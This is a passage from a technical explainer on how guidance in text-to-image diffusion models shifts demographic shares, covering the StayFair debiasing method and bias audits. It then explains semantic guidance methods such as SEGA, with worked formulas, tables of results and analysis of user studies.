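men: (1 − q) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ʷ

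The share of women is their weight divided by the sum of the weights for women and men. Suppose women make up 30% of "doctor" images at w = 1 and 50% of images under the null prompt. At w = 2, the weights are 0.18 for women and 0.98 for men, so the share of women is 15.5%. The table continues this example and adds two more with invented shares.

| Prompt | Null prompt | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
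|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor" | 50% | 30% | 15.5% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| Small female majority | 60% | 55% | 49.9% | 44.8% | 24.4% |
| Female minority that grows | 35% | 40% | 45.2% | 50.5% | 72.8% |

When the prompt yields a small majority of women, it still yields fewer than the null prompt does. Guidance amplifies this difference, so men are the majority by w = 2. In the last row, women start as a minority but are more common under the prompt than under the null prompt, so guidance raises their share close to half at w = 3 and makes them the majority at higher w.

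The rule is simpler in log-odds, log(share/(1 − share)):

log-odds at w = log-odds of p + (w − 1) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q).

Each unit of w adds the same amount. Whether the share of women rises or falls depends only on whether p is above or below q, not on which group is in the majority.

### Why measured shifts are milder

In real images, gender is one of many features that make a picture recognisable as a doctor. Suppose the null prompt gives 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men, of which 30 women and 70 men are clearly doctors. If the prompt selects these 100 images and all of them fit it equally well, women make up 30% at w = 1 and at every higher scale, because p₁/p₀ is the same for all 100 images and raising it to a power doesn't change their relative probabilities. The formula would give 7.3% women at w = 3. Real prompts fall between these two cases, since a white coat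 or a stethoscope may count for far more than gender.

Samplers also don't reach the tilted distribution, and a share already near 0% or 100% can't change much. Many tests start well above w = 1, so they miss the range in which shares change fastest.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the whole range of guidance scales in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, using a toy dataset of coloured digits. The digits stand for occupations and their colour, red or green, for gender. The red share ranges from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At w = 1, the generated shares differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points. The gap widened as w rose, with about two thirds of the widening between the two lowest scales.

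The direction of the shifts fitted the formula well. A fit in log-odds predicted each digit's red share at w = 5 from its share at w = 1 with an R² of 0.95. The fitted curve predicted no change for a digit with a red share of 45%, close to the 50% in the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues then guided one diffusion model with two separate classifiers, trained on data with opposite colour associations. The shares moved in opposite directions, so the effect of guidance depends on more than the model's own imbalance.

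In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 Stable Diffusion images at each of five guidance scales for doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers. As the scale rose, so did the share of the more common gender and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Adding random noise to the prompt's vectors, another way to weaken the prompt, lowered both. A lower scale therefore makes the shares more even but reduces prompt adherence. The size of that reduction is uncertain, because part of the higher score could come from CLIP's own gender associations.

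### Model bias and guidance bias

If the group share depends on the scale, a single measurement cannot show how much of a gap comes from guidance. Kim and colleagues (2026) split the gap from the target into two parts:

total bias = (share at w − share at reference scale) + (share at reference scale − target).

The first bracket is the *guidance bias*, and the second is the *model bias*. The reference scale is w = 1 for an ordinary model, and the scale used in debiasing for a debiased model. Suppose the target is 50% women and a model produces 40% at the reference scale and 28% at the scale a user chooses. The model bias is −10 percentage points, the guidance bias is −12, and the total is −22. The two biases can also offset each other. If guidance instead raised the share to 52%, the guidance bias would be +12 and the total only +2.

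Comparing models at one fixed scale does not separate the associations they learned from the effect of guidance. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, which produced 2,000 images each for 20 occupations, all at w = 7.5. Men appeared in 77.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% from 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from SD3 Medium. About 48% of US scientists are women, but the four models showed women in 1% to 18% of their scientist images. These figures describe what users get at that setting, but they do not establish that SDXL learned stronger associations than its predecessors, because the same w can shift the shares of different models by different amounts.

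### A condition for constant shares

Let f be the probability p(c|z) that caption c fits a noisy image z, which guidance raises to the power w. In the tilted distribution, the ratio of women to men is

ratio at w = ratio at w = 0 × (average of fʷ over women)/(average of fʷ over men).

Both averages are over images from the null prompt. *Strong Demographic Parity*, a fairness criterion for classifiers, requires f to have the same distribution of values in both groups. Kim and colleagues (2026) apply the criterion at every noise level. If the criterion holds, the two averages of fʷ are equal for every w, so the last fraction is 1 and the ratio stays constant.

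Two groups with the same average f can still have unequal shares at high guidance scales. Suppose f is 0.5 for every woman, while half the men have 0.2 and half have 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so if the null prompt gives equal numbers of each, the split is even at w = 1. At w = 3, the average of f³ is 0.125 for women and 0.26 for men, and the share of women falls to 32%. High scales favour the group whose best examples fit the caption most closely, even if its members fit no better on average.

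The criterion is hard to meet because the shares can stay constant only if the null prompt (w = 0) and plain sampling from the prompt (w = 1) give the same ratio of women to men. No single null prompt can match the ratios for both "a nurse" and "a mechanic". The proof applies to the tilted distribution, and Kim and colleagues extend it to an actual sampling process only for normally distributed images and a simple exponential form of f. They treat the criterion as an approximate guide for trained networks.

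### StayFair and its adaptive null prompt

StayFair, Kim and colleagues' method, applies this idea in two ways. In classifier guidance, the predecessor of classifier-free guidance, a separate classifier supplies f directly. StayFair trains this classifier with a penalty for any difference between its output distributions for women and men. Kim and colleagues generated smiling and blond people at scales from 0 to 13, using a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The *range*, the highest female share across the scales minus the lowest, fell from 20.6 to 3.5 points for smiling people and from 39.2 to 12.4 for blond people. Two standard methods for training fairer classifiers left ranges of 11.0 and 11.9 points for smiling people. FID also improved, from 17.99 to 16.66 for smiling people and from 22.70 to 19.68 for blond people. Kim and colleagues measured it against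 real photographs in the target proportions so that balance alone would not worsen it.

Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to retrain, so StayFair changes the null prompt instead. For each prompt y, it shifts the null prompt's text embedding E, the vectors from the text encoder:

E(null for y) = E(null) + α(y) × (E(male) − E(female))/‖E(male) − E(female)‖.

Because the sampler subtracts the null-prompt estimate, moving the null prompt toward "male" makes the images more likely to show women. The number α(y) sets the size and direction of the shift, and a wrong value can increase the bias. The more accurate version of StayFair searches for the α that keeps the female share most nearly constant across guidance scales, which requires generating many images for every prompt. Another version needs less computation. It generates five images at the lowest scale and five at the highest,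 counts the women in each set, and looks up an α that worked for prompts with similar counts.

Autoguidance, which uses the same prompt for both estimates, also causes less guidance bias but improves prompt adherence less. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the related method PAG had a range of only 6.4 points, but its CLIP score was 25.38, compared with StayFair's 27.62.

### Results on three image models

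Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the search version on 33 occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an {occupation}". For each model, they did three runs of 100 images at each of five evenly spaced scales. They used CLIP to label gender and discarded images where its confidence was below 0.7. The worst gap in the table is the largest distance from 50% women at any of the five scales, averaged over occupations.

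| Model | Scales | Worst gap in points, ordinary → StayFair | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5–12.5 | 32.5 → 30.8 | 27.61 → 27.62 |
| SD3 Medium | 1.5–7.5 | 43.0 → 36.6 | 27.36 → 27.38 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B Base | 1.0–5.0 | 44.3 → 36.0 | 28.18 → 28.17 |

On FLUX.2, the range fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points, and the average gap across guidance scales shrank by 6.7 points. Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved least, partly because its lowest guidance scale was already 2.5. Aesthetic scores and PickScore barely changed on any model.

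Chance accounts for a good deal of these ranges. The highest of five measured shares will exceed the lowest even if guidance has no effect. With 100 independent images per scale and a true share of 10%, the expected difference is about 7 points, although reusing the same starting noise at every scale would reduce it. The fall from 15.9 to 8.4 on FLUX.2 may therefore understate how much of the real drift StayFair removed.

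The lower-compute version did less well on prompts missing from its lookup table. On SD3, over the same occupations and four wordings, the range was 9.9 points with ordinary guidance, 8.6 with the lower-compute version and 7.8 with the full search. Five images give a poor estimate of a share, so the method sometimes picked an α of the wrong size or sign.

For race, Kim and colleagues sorted SD3's images into four groups. StayFair reduced the range from 20.2 to 16.0 points. With ordinary guidance, the majority group's share rose in images of authors, but in images of singers and scientists a minority group's share rose and the majority's fell. This can happen because the formula favours the group whose share under the prompt is largest relative to its share under the null prompt.

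### Models that developers have already debiased

Debiasing a model at one guidance scale does not keep it balanced at others. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, both debiased at a guidance scale of w = 7.5. One was made with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits the cross-attention weights for chosen concepts. The other, labelled FT, has a text encoder fine-tuned to produce a target distribution. Kim and colleagues also tried to extend the debiasing to more scales, either by drawing random scales during the process or by making a separate model for each scale. The table gives the range of the female share, in percentage points, over scales from 2.5 to 12.5.

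| Method | Debiased at w = 7.5 | Random scales | One model per scale | Debiased at w = 7.5, with StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 13.2 | 13.7 | 30.6 | 7.6 |
| FT | 19.3 | 12.0 | 17.9 | 9.4 |

Separate models failed to keep the shares constant because each had its own remaining bias, toward either women or men. Random scales helped FT, but its average gap from 50% grew from 14.1 to 16.5 points. To add StayFair, Kim and colleagues kept the debiased model's guided estimate at w = 7.5 and used the new guidance only for the difference between 7.5 and the chosen scale. The average gap hardly changed (13.8 points for FT), and the worst gap fell by 1.2 points for UCE and 3.1 for FT.

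An audit by a different group shows how much bias can remain after StayFair. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examined Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three prompts. They trained a small network to predict how CLIP's "masculine" score changes during denoising, then used its predictions instead of generating full images. A prompt passed if its average score stayed within 10 points of 50 at every tested guidance scale. The table gives confidence intervals for the largest gap.

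| Prompt | Ordinary guidance | With StayFair | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 37–47 | 16–26 | Fail |
| Librarian | 41–51 | 34–44 | Fail |
| Scientist | 7–17 | 4–14 | Inconclusive |

The lawyer images became much more balanced, but the librarian images only a little. StayFair is designed to reduce guidance bias, so a large model bias can remain afterward. The predictions are also imperfect. They matched the real score distributions to within sampling error in 18 of 24 checks on guidance scales that the small network had not trained on.

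### Why male majorities grow more

Guidance can also partly explain why image models exaggerate male majorities more often than female ones. Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the lowest and highest guidance scales for 25 occupations with known US workforce shares, using four wordings for each. On FLUX.2, raising the scale increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases for mostly male occupations, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases for mostly female ones. Where these shares rose, the average increase was 18.2 percentage points for men and 13.1 for women. The difference was smaller on SD3, where the share of men rose in 75.0% of cases for mostly male occupations and the share of women rose in 70.8% for mostly female ones. The average increases were 8.4 points for men and 5.2 for women.

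The formula suggests a reason, since guidance should leave the female share unchanged where it equals the share under the null prompt. In the measured data, that point was 61% women for SD3 and 63% for FLUX.2, so both models' null prompts appear to favour women. If an occupation has 55% women at a low scale, that share then falls as the scale rises, as in the second row of the worked example.

Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the null prompt toward "male". The points of no change moved to 52% and 50%. The difference in amplification between the two sides fell from 3.8 to 0.3 points on SD3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2, so the asymmetry that remained on FLUX.2 must have other causes too. The training data are not public, so outsiders cannot check why the null prompts are skewed toward women, but Kim and colleagues suggest that rebalancing during training may be responsible.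 If so, an attempt to include more women would have produced more male images at commonly used guidance scales. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the point of no change was below 50% women.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse the direction of the shift. If one neutral phrasing puts a group's share of an occupation's images just above the point of no change and another puts it just below, raising the guidance scale moves the two shares further apart.

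### Other sampler settings

The number of denoising steps also changes group shares in a fixed model. Roos and colleagues trained small diffusion models on datasets with a built-in imbalance. In Biased MNIST, each digit has an assigned background colour that appears in a set proportion of its training images, such as 90%. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, most people labelled "young" are women and most labelled "old" are men. With low guidance scales and few denoising steps, these common pairings made up a smaller share of the models' output than of the training data. At higher guidance scales, they made up a larger share of the same models' output than of the training data.

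Using more denoising steps also tended to make the common pairings more frequent, as with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 lawyers described earlier. Roos and colleagues propose that a sampler with few steps makes early numerical errors that push some images toward rarer pairings, and that later steps correct the image without reversing the change.

In Biased MNIST, adding more fresh noise at intermediate noise levels also made common pairings more frequent, while adding it at the very start or end of sampling made almost no difference. Roos and colleagues suggest that the background colour takes shape at these intermediate levels, when a random disturbance is more likely to land on a common combination than a rare one. The results do not yet fit a single explanation, because the number of steps mattered in Biased MNIST only if the sampler added fresh noise, but mattered in Stable Diffusion 2.1 even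 without it.

These effects make model bias harder to define, because a reference share depends on the sampler and the number of steps as well as on w. Roos and colleagues argue that sampling with many small steps probably comes closest to the distribution the network learned, but few users generate images that way.

### Amplification compared with the training data

A shift between guidance scales is easier to establish than amplification of the training data, because the prompt stays the same. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how much the choice of training images affects the result. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, generating 500 images for each of four prompts, and compared them with 500 images per occupation from LAION, the training collection. For each occupation they calculated

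amplification = |generated share − 50| − |training share − 50|.

If women make up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The calculation left out occupations whose majority gender differed between the two sets. The averages, in points, depended strongly on which captions they included:

| Training images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
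|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| No gender words in the caption | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

People tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions stated the gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of the images of male mechanics. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't state gender, and a smaller share of those images show women. Comparing the model's output with all mechanic images therefore overstates how far the model departs from what it learned. People also use words differently in captions and prompts. "President" in a caption often refers to the head of a company or club, while the model mostly drew heads of state.

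About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared with the closest match. The remaining amplification varied with the prompt's wording. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues found minimal amplification when they used the training captions as prompts. However, more than half of those captions state the gender, so this test leaves guidance little opportunity to shift the shares.

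The caption explanation and guidance bias are compatible. Captions help explain the share a model produces for a short prompt at w = 1, and guidance then changes that share. Since Seshadri and colleagues used a fixed guidance scale, their remaining 4 points could be partly due to guidance bias. The coloured digits separate the two effects most clearly, because the prompts were identical to the training labels. The generated shares stayed close to those in the data without guidance and moved away from them when guidance was applied.

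A larger audit by Friedrich and colleagues compared 1.83 million LAION training images of more than 150 occupations with portraits generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. The generated images amplified the gender imbalance for 56% of the occupations, such as firefighters, kept it about the same for 22%, such as coaches, and reduced it for 22%, such as designers. Teachers were almost evenly split by gender in LAION but not in the generated images.

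The 56% is probably too high an estimate of what the model itself adds. The audit used one female share for all of an occupation's LAION images, so images of people whose gender is unexpected for the job, and is stated in the caption, would make the training data look more balanced than the images that match a plain prompt. Some occupations may also be in the wrong category by chance, because each generated share is based on 250 images. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the training data, the training objective and CLIP's own associations combined.

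## Semantic guidance: adding and subtracting concepts during sampling

Semantic guidance changes an attribute deliberately, whereas the guidance scale shifts group shares only as a side effect. In *The Stable Artist*, the forerunner of SEGA, Brack, Schramowski and colleagues (2022) started from "a portrait of a king" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They subtracted the direction for "male" and added the one for "female", and the same seed produced a queen in a similar composition. Researchers already knew this kind of arithmetic from word vectors, where "king" minus "male" plus "female" is close to "queen".

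### Combining noise estimates before SEGA

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, split a description into separate concepts and combined their noise estimates. To show all the concepts in one image, their sampler uses

guided = null + w₁ × (concept₁ − null) + w₂ × (concept₂ − null) + …

With a single concept, this is classifier-free guidance. The sum follows from Bayes' rule if the concepts are independent of each other once the image is known. The probability of an image x given all the concepts is then proportional to

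p(x) × p(x|c₁)/p(x) × p(x|c₂)/p(x) × …,

and taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into the sum above. To leave a concept out, the sampler uses

guided = null + w × (prompt − unwanted).

This is the same as null + w × (prompt − null) − w × (unwanted − null), so it subtracts the unwanted concept's direction with the same weight, w, that it gives the prompt's. Liu and colleagues caution that negation alone is ill-defined, because the opposite of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise. Their formula therefore always includes a concept that the image should show.

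Composable diffusion applies each direction to the whole latent from the first step. This works well for building a scene from parts, but asking for a small change can rearrange the whole picture.

### One step of SEGA

SEGA uses the same directions but limits where they act. At each step, the network produces an estimate for each concept as well as those for the null prompt and the prompt. The concept direction is

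direction = concept − null.

To remove the concept instead of adding it, the sampler reverses the sign. It then ranks the entries by absolute value, keeps those at or above a chosen percentile λ, and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying the remaining entries by the edit scale s gives the edit:

edit = s × direction where |direction| reaches its λ-th percentile, and 0 elsewhere.

Each concept can have its own λ and s. The sampler adds up the edits, with weights if the user wants them:

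final estimate = null + w × (prompt − null) + edit₁ + edit₂ + …

The table follows five invented entries through one step, keeping the two largest and using s = 5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction | 0.02 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| After the threshold | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Edit | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Guided estimate for the prompt | 2.45 | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
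| Final estimate, concept added | 2.45 | −2.60 | −0.35 | 5.10 | 1.10 |
| Final estimate, concept subtracted | 2.45 | 2.40 | −0.35 | −3.90 | 1.10 |

Keeping two of five entries corresponds to λ = 0.6. Real edits are much sparser. In *SEGA*'s experiments, 1 to 5% of the entries were enough for most changes, which means a λ between 0.95 and 0.99. One step's edit then changes between 164 and 819 of the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's latent.

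The threshold also determines where in the image the edit acts. Since each position in the latent has four entries, 819 entries cover between 5% and 20% of the image. When the researchers added glasses to a portrait, the selected entries clustered where the glasses appeared. The sampler recomputes this region at every step, so no one has to draw a mask. But the threshold restricts only where the edit is applied. Other parts of the image can still change, because the network's next estimates depend on the whole edited latent.

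According to *SEGA*, the largest entries of a direction alone encode the concept. This is an empirical claim, since the discarded entries are small individually but large in total. The entries roughly follow a normal distribution, in which the largest 5% account for only about 28% of the squared length.

*The Stable Artist* used an earlier form of this step. It compared the prompt's estimate with the concept's, entry by entry, against a fixed threshold between −1 and 1, so the number of edited entries varied from image to image. The strength at each entry depended on the gap between the two estimates and on a scale that could go up to 5,000. Brack and colleagues clipped the resulting factor to avoid artifacts. The edit was also inside the guidance term,

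null + w × (prompt − null + edit),

so raising w strengthened the edit too. SEGA's percentile fixes how many entries change, and moving the edit outside the brackets separates the edit scale from the guidance scale.

### Warm-up and momentum

The early sampling steps determine the composition, so an edit that begins immediately can replace the original picture with a different one. SEGA therefore has a *warm-up* setting, δ, which delays the edit by δ steps. A longer warm-up preserves more of the layout but weakens the edit.

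*Momentum* strengthens an edit that keeps pushing an entry in the same direction. The sampler keeps a running average ν, which starts at zero, and adds a fraction m of it to the edit:

γₜ = editₜ + m × νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β × νₜ + (1 − β) × γₜ

Here editₜ is the sum of the edits at step t, and the sampler adds γₜ to the guided estimate. The number β, from 0 to just below 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose the edit for one entry is 4.5 at every step, with m = 0.5 and β = 0.6. Then γ is 4.5, 5.4 and 6.12 in the first three steps, and it approaches 9. If the edit changed sign from step to step, the average would stay small.

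The average builds up during the warm-up, before the sampler applies the edit. With a warm-up of two steps, the first edit in the example is 6.12 instead of 4.5, so momentum can make up for some of the strength lost by starting late. It also weakens the threshold's effect slightly, because an entry that no longer reaches the percentile is still edited by momentum from earlier steps.

### Choosing the settings

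The values below are those *SEGA* recommends for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Setting | Recommended values | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Edit scale s | 3–4 for subtle changes, up to 20 or more for strong ones | The concept becomes more pronounced |
| Threshold λ | At least 0.95 for most edits, 0.8–0.9 for a new style | Less of the image changes |
| Warm-up δ | About 5 to change composition, 15 or more for details | The layout survives better, but the edit is weaker |
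| Momentum m | Optional, between 0 and 1 | The edit grows over time, especially after a long warm-up |

Different combinations of these settings can often produce the same change but affect the rest of the picture differently. A high edit scale with a high threshold changes a few entries a lot, while a lower scale with a lower threshold changes many entries a little. The second combination suits a painting style but not a pair of glasses.

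*SEGA* states that scales above 20 often leave image quality intact, but it supports this with example images rather than measurements at each scale. An edit can also raise the effective guidance scale, so a large enough edit should produce the same strong colours. Only the entries that pass the threshold contribute to this increase, which may explain why SEGA tolerates larger scales than a method that adds the whole direction.

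Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025), in *FreeSliders*, studied such a method. It describes an attribute by two opposite texts, such as "brand new" and "wrecked" for the condition of a car, and adds

η × (positive concept − negative concept)

to the noise estimate, where η is the edit scale. The null prompt cancels out, so this is the same as adding one concept direction and subtracting its opposite, without a threshold. Ezra and colleagues found that an image could keep a high CLIP score for the concept after it had visibly degraded. They therefore divided the CLIP score by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and used the largest scale at which this ratio stayed above a set level. In their example for "smiling", that scale was 8. Other concepts had different limits, so no single maximum is safe for all edits.

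### What the theory guarantees

The Bayes argument for prompt − null also applies to concept − null. Without the threshold, adding a concept with edit scale s multiplies guidance's target density by p(concept|z)ˢ, as if the model contained a classifier that rated every noisy image for the concept. *SEGA* gives this derivation with the same caveat that Ho and Salimans attach to ordinary guidance, that it guarantees nothing about a trained network's output. The derivation also doesn't cover what remains of the direction after the threshold deletes 95 to 99% of its entries.

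Adding several concepts requires the further assumption that their directions don't interfere. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which summing the directions provably works. In the simplest case, each direction changes its own set of pixels and leaves the rest as they are in a shared background.

They tested this with images of simple rendered objects, where each distribution had one object at a fixed place. When they measured every direction from an empty background, the sum produced several objects in the right places, although the results got worse with more objects. When they used the unconditional distribution as the baseline, with one object at a random place, the method failed completely and often drew no objects. Attributes could also interfere with each other. Yellow objects combined well with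 blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or gray ones. Yellow differs from the gray background mainly in the blue colour channel, and it combined well only with colours whose blue channel is close to the background's.

SEGA only partly meets these conditions. Its threshold confines each direction to a few entries, which makes overlap less likely, but it measures directions from the null prompt, which corresponds to the baseline that failed. Two concepts that each keep a random 5% of the entries would share about 41 by chance. A beard and a smile probably share many more, because both change the area around the mouth. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so SEGA can still work, but only experiments can show whether two particular concepts interfere.

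### Four properties of concept directions

*SEGA* describes four properties and illustrates most of them with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Robustness* means that a concept works in many kinds of picture without further instructions. For example, guidance toward "glasses" added glasses to subjects in quite different images, though the text didn't describe how they should fit.

*Uniqueness* means that a direction can be reused. The researchers calculated the "glasses" direction on one image and added it while generating others, including a drawing. This worked only with the same seed and a similar composition. In one set of six further images, three gained glasses, and the other three didn't but showed no damage. A direction therefore depends on the noise and layout it came from, and SEGA normally recalculates it for every image and step.

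*Monotonicity* means that a higher edit scale gives more of the concept. A smile widened as the scale rose, and in "a crowded boulevard", the researchers could remove people and trees gradually and independently. But Ezra and colleagues found that equal steps in scale often produced uneven changes, and they had to fit a curve for each concept to space the changes evenly.

*Isolation* means that concepts don't interfere with each other. It is the most important property for changing one attribute of a person while keeping the others, and the researchers tested it with human raters.

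### User studies on faces

The main study used 250 images from the prompt "an image of the face of a random person", each with its own seed. The researchers edited ten attributes, including gender, glasses, smile and beard. For gender, they used two concepts at once, removing "male" and adding "female". They first tried counting the results with a classifier that was over 95% accurate on real celebrity photographs, but its accuracy on the generated faces was below 20% for some attributes. They therefore paid three people to label each image and counted an image only if at least two agreed on its label.

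Adding an attribute succeeded in 95.0% of 1,922 cases, and removing one in 92.1% of 420. Of 241 images, the gender edit worked on all those with an agreed label. The lowest rates for additions were 82.1% for baldness and 82.7% for bangs. Long hair fills much of a portrait, so removing it probably needs stronger settings than the study used. Raters seemed unsure what "bangs" meant. Some removal results are based on very few images, such as six for glasses and 18 for baldness.

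To test whether edits interfere with one another, the researchers applied four at once. Glasses, a smile, curls and a beard all appeared in 90.7% of 55 images. In a second set of 45 images, removing a smile while adding makeup, a hat and a female appearance succeeded on all four counts in 75.6%. Individual attributes succeeded in 88.6% to 100% of images, similar to the rates for single edits, which suggests little interference. At those rates, if the edits failed independently, all four would succeed in about 95% of the first set and 85% of the second. The measured rates are lower, but disagreements among raters may account for some of the difference.

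Raters judged only whether the attribute was visible, so an edit that turned the subject into a different person could still count as a success. The high success rates are good evidence that SEGA can produce an attribute in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but weaker evidence that it leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

The edited faces also had a better FID than the originals (59.86 versus 117.73), measured against FFHQ, a collection of real face photographs. In the examples, the extra guidance removed distortions around the eyes and mouth. But 250 images are far too few for a reliable FID. If the edited set combined the results for all the attributes, it was more varied than the original set and several times larger, which would lower its FID even if the individual images were no better.

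SEGA also works on DeepFloyd IF, which generates pixels directly instead of using latent diffusion. *SEGA* reports results on a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. When the method subtracted the concepts listed by Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method for suppressing such images, the share of inappropriate images from DeepFloyd IF fell from 38% to 15%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share fell from 38% to 11%.

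### Comparison with other editing methods

A second study compared SEGA with composable diffusion and two methods that do not edit noise estimates. One, Prompt-to-Prompt, reuses the original image's cross-attention weights while generating from a changed prompt. The other, by Wu and colleagues and called Disentanglement in *SEGA*, searches for a suitable mixture of two text embeddings for each edit. The researchers chose each method's best settings on one set of seeds, then generated the test images from other seeds without selecting among the results. Raters judged whether each edit had succeeded.

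| Method | Several edits at once | Minor change | New style | Removing an object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composable diffusion | 35% | 72% | 100% | 35% | 61% |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 35% | 68% | 65% | 5% | 43% |
| Disentanglement | 35% | 65% | 65% | 0% | 41% |
| SEGA | 80% | 91% | 90% | 30% | 73% |

Most of these rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 images per task. The 5-point difference between SEGA and composable diffusion on removal would then be a single image. SEGA's lead on making several edits at once is too large to be chance. All the methods did badly at removal, often because they removed only some of the unwanted objects.

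Composable diffusion came closest to SEGA overall but changed the rest of the picture more. Where both methods succeeded, raters found SEGA's image closer to the original in 83% of pairs and composable diffusion's in 13%. Examples in *The Stable Artist* show the same difference. When Brack and colleagues applied the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* to a castle beside a river, composable diffusion moved toward a copy of the painting and lost the castle as the guidance got stronger. Prompt-to-Prompt kept the scene but required all the changes to be in one prompt, and it added several boats instead of the one requested.

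Composable diffusion and SEGA start from the same directions, so SEGA's advantage must come from the threshold, the warm-up, momentum and the separate edit scales. Brack and colleagues did not measure these components individually. They also noticed that Stable Diffusion tends to cover a removed object with new details and seldom reveals what would have been behind it, so even a successful removal can add something that nobody requested.

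### The cost of each concept

SEGA needs no training, but each concept adds one network evaluation per step. Editing with one concept therefore takes three evaluations per step instead of the usual two, and the gender edit, which uses "male" and "female", takes four. An implementation can process all the texts in one batch, which saves time if the graphics processor has spare capacity. Without momentum, the sampler could also skip the concept estimates during the warm-up.

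The actual delay depends on the model. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, measured how much time the second evaluation for ordinary guidance adds to each step. These figures give a rough idea of what one further concept would cost:

| Model | One evaluation | Added by a second |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 75 ms | 25 ms (34%) |
| SD3.5 Large | 231 ms | 219 ms (95%) |
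| FLUX | 487 ms | 488 ms (100%) |

The alternative is to train a small add-on for each concept. Concept Sliders, which does this, took 22 minutes to train per concept in tests by Ezra and colleagues. It then generated each image in 6.5 seconds, compared with 9.5 seconds for their own method, which calculates the direction during sampling. Saving 3 seconds per image makes up for the training time after about 440 images, so training is better for one fixed edit at large scale but not for trying out many concepts.

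### Flow-based transformers

The experiments in *SEGA* use older architectures than SD3 and FLUX. In theory, the same arithmetic applies to models that predict velocities. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) proves that diffusion guidance also works for flow models with the usual Gaussian noise when scaled by a factor that depends only on the time step.

That factor is the same for every entry at a given step, so the percentile selects the same entries and the edit scale keeps its meaning. Only momentum behaves differently, because it averages over steps with different factors. The recommended threshold of 0.95 to 0.99 may also need adjusting, since it comes from experiments on Stable Diffusion's latent.

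Few measurements exist for newer models. Ezra and colleagues tested their unthresholded version on ten image concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 100 starting images for each. The unthresholded version covered a slightly wider range of each concept than Concept Sliders (2.85 against 2.54, measured by CLIP) and changed the images less (an LPIPS of 0.018 against 0.062). It also had a wider range in the appearance tests on CogVideoX-2B, a transformer-based video model (1.52 against 1.17). For SD3 they show only example images, in which the directions still have a visible effect, but examples alone can't establish how reliable the directions are.

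Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, are more sceptical. They argue that editing methods for older diffusion models don't transfer directly to models such as FLUX, because text and image features change each other throughout the network. Their own method edits the outputs of FLUX's attention layers. They compared it with LEDITS++, a later method that also uses semantic guidance on noise estimates, by adding eyeglasses or smiles to 60 images:

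| Method and model | CLIP match to the edit, glasses / smile | CLIP similarity to the original, glasses / smile | Rating by 50 people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ on SDXL | 0.372 / 0.363 | 0.864 / 0.866 | 3.04 |
| FluxSpace on FLUX.1-dev | 0.318 / 0.350 | 0.942 / 0.904 | 4.19 |

LEDITS++ produced stronger edits, while FluxSpace preserved the person better, which raters preferred. But the two methods ran on different models, so the comparison supports editing attention outputs on FLUX without showing how the older noise-estimate directions would perform there. Guidance distillation also makes FLUX.1-dev a difficult case. A user can still run it with different texts and subtract the results, but the difference no longer has the simple meaning that the Bayes argument gives it.

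### Distilled models with few steps

The evidence is clearer for models distilled to generate an image in one to eight steps, such as FLUX.1 [schnell] and SD3.5 Large Turbo. These models normally run without classifier-free guidance, and applying it damages their images.

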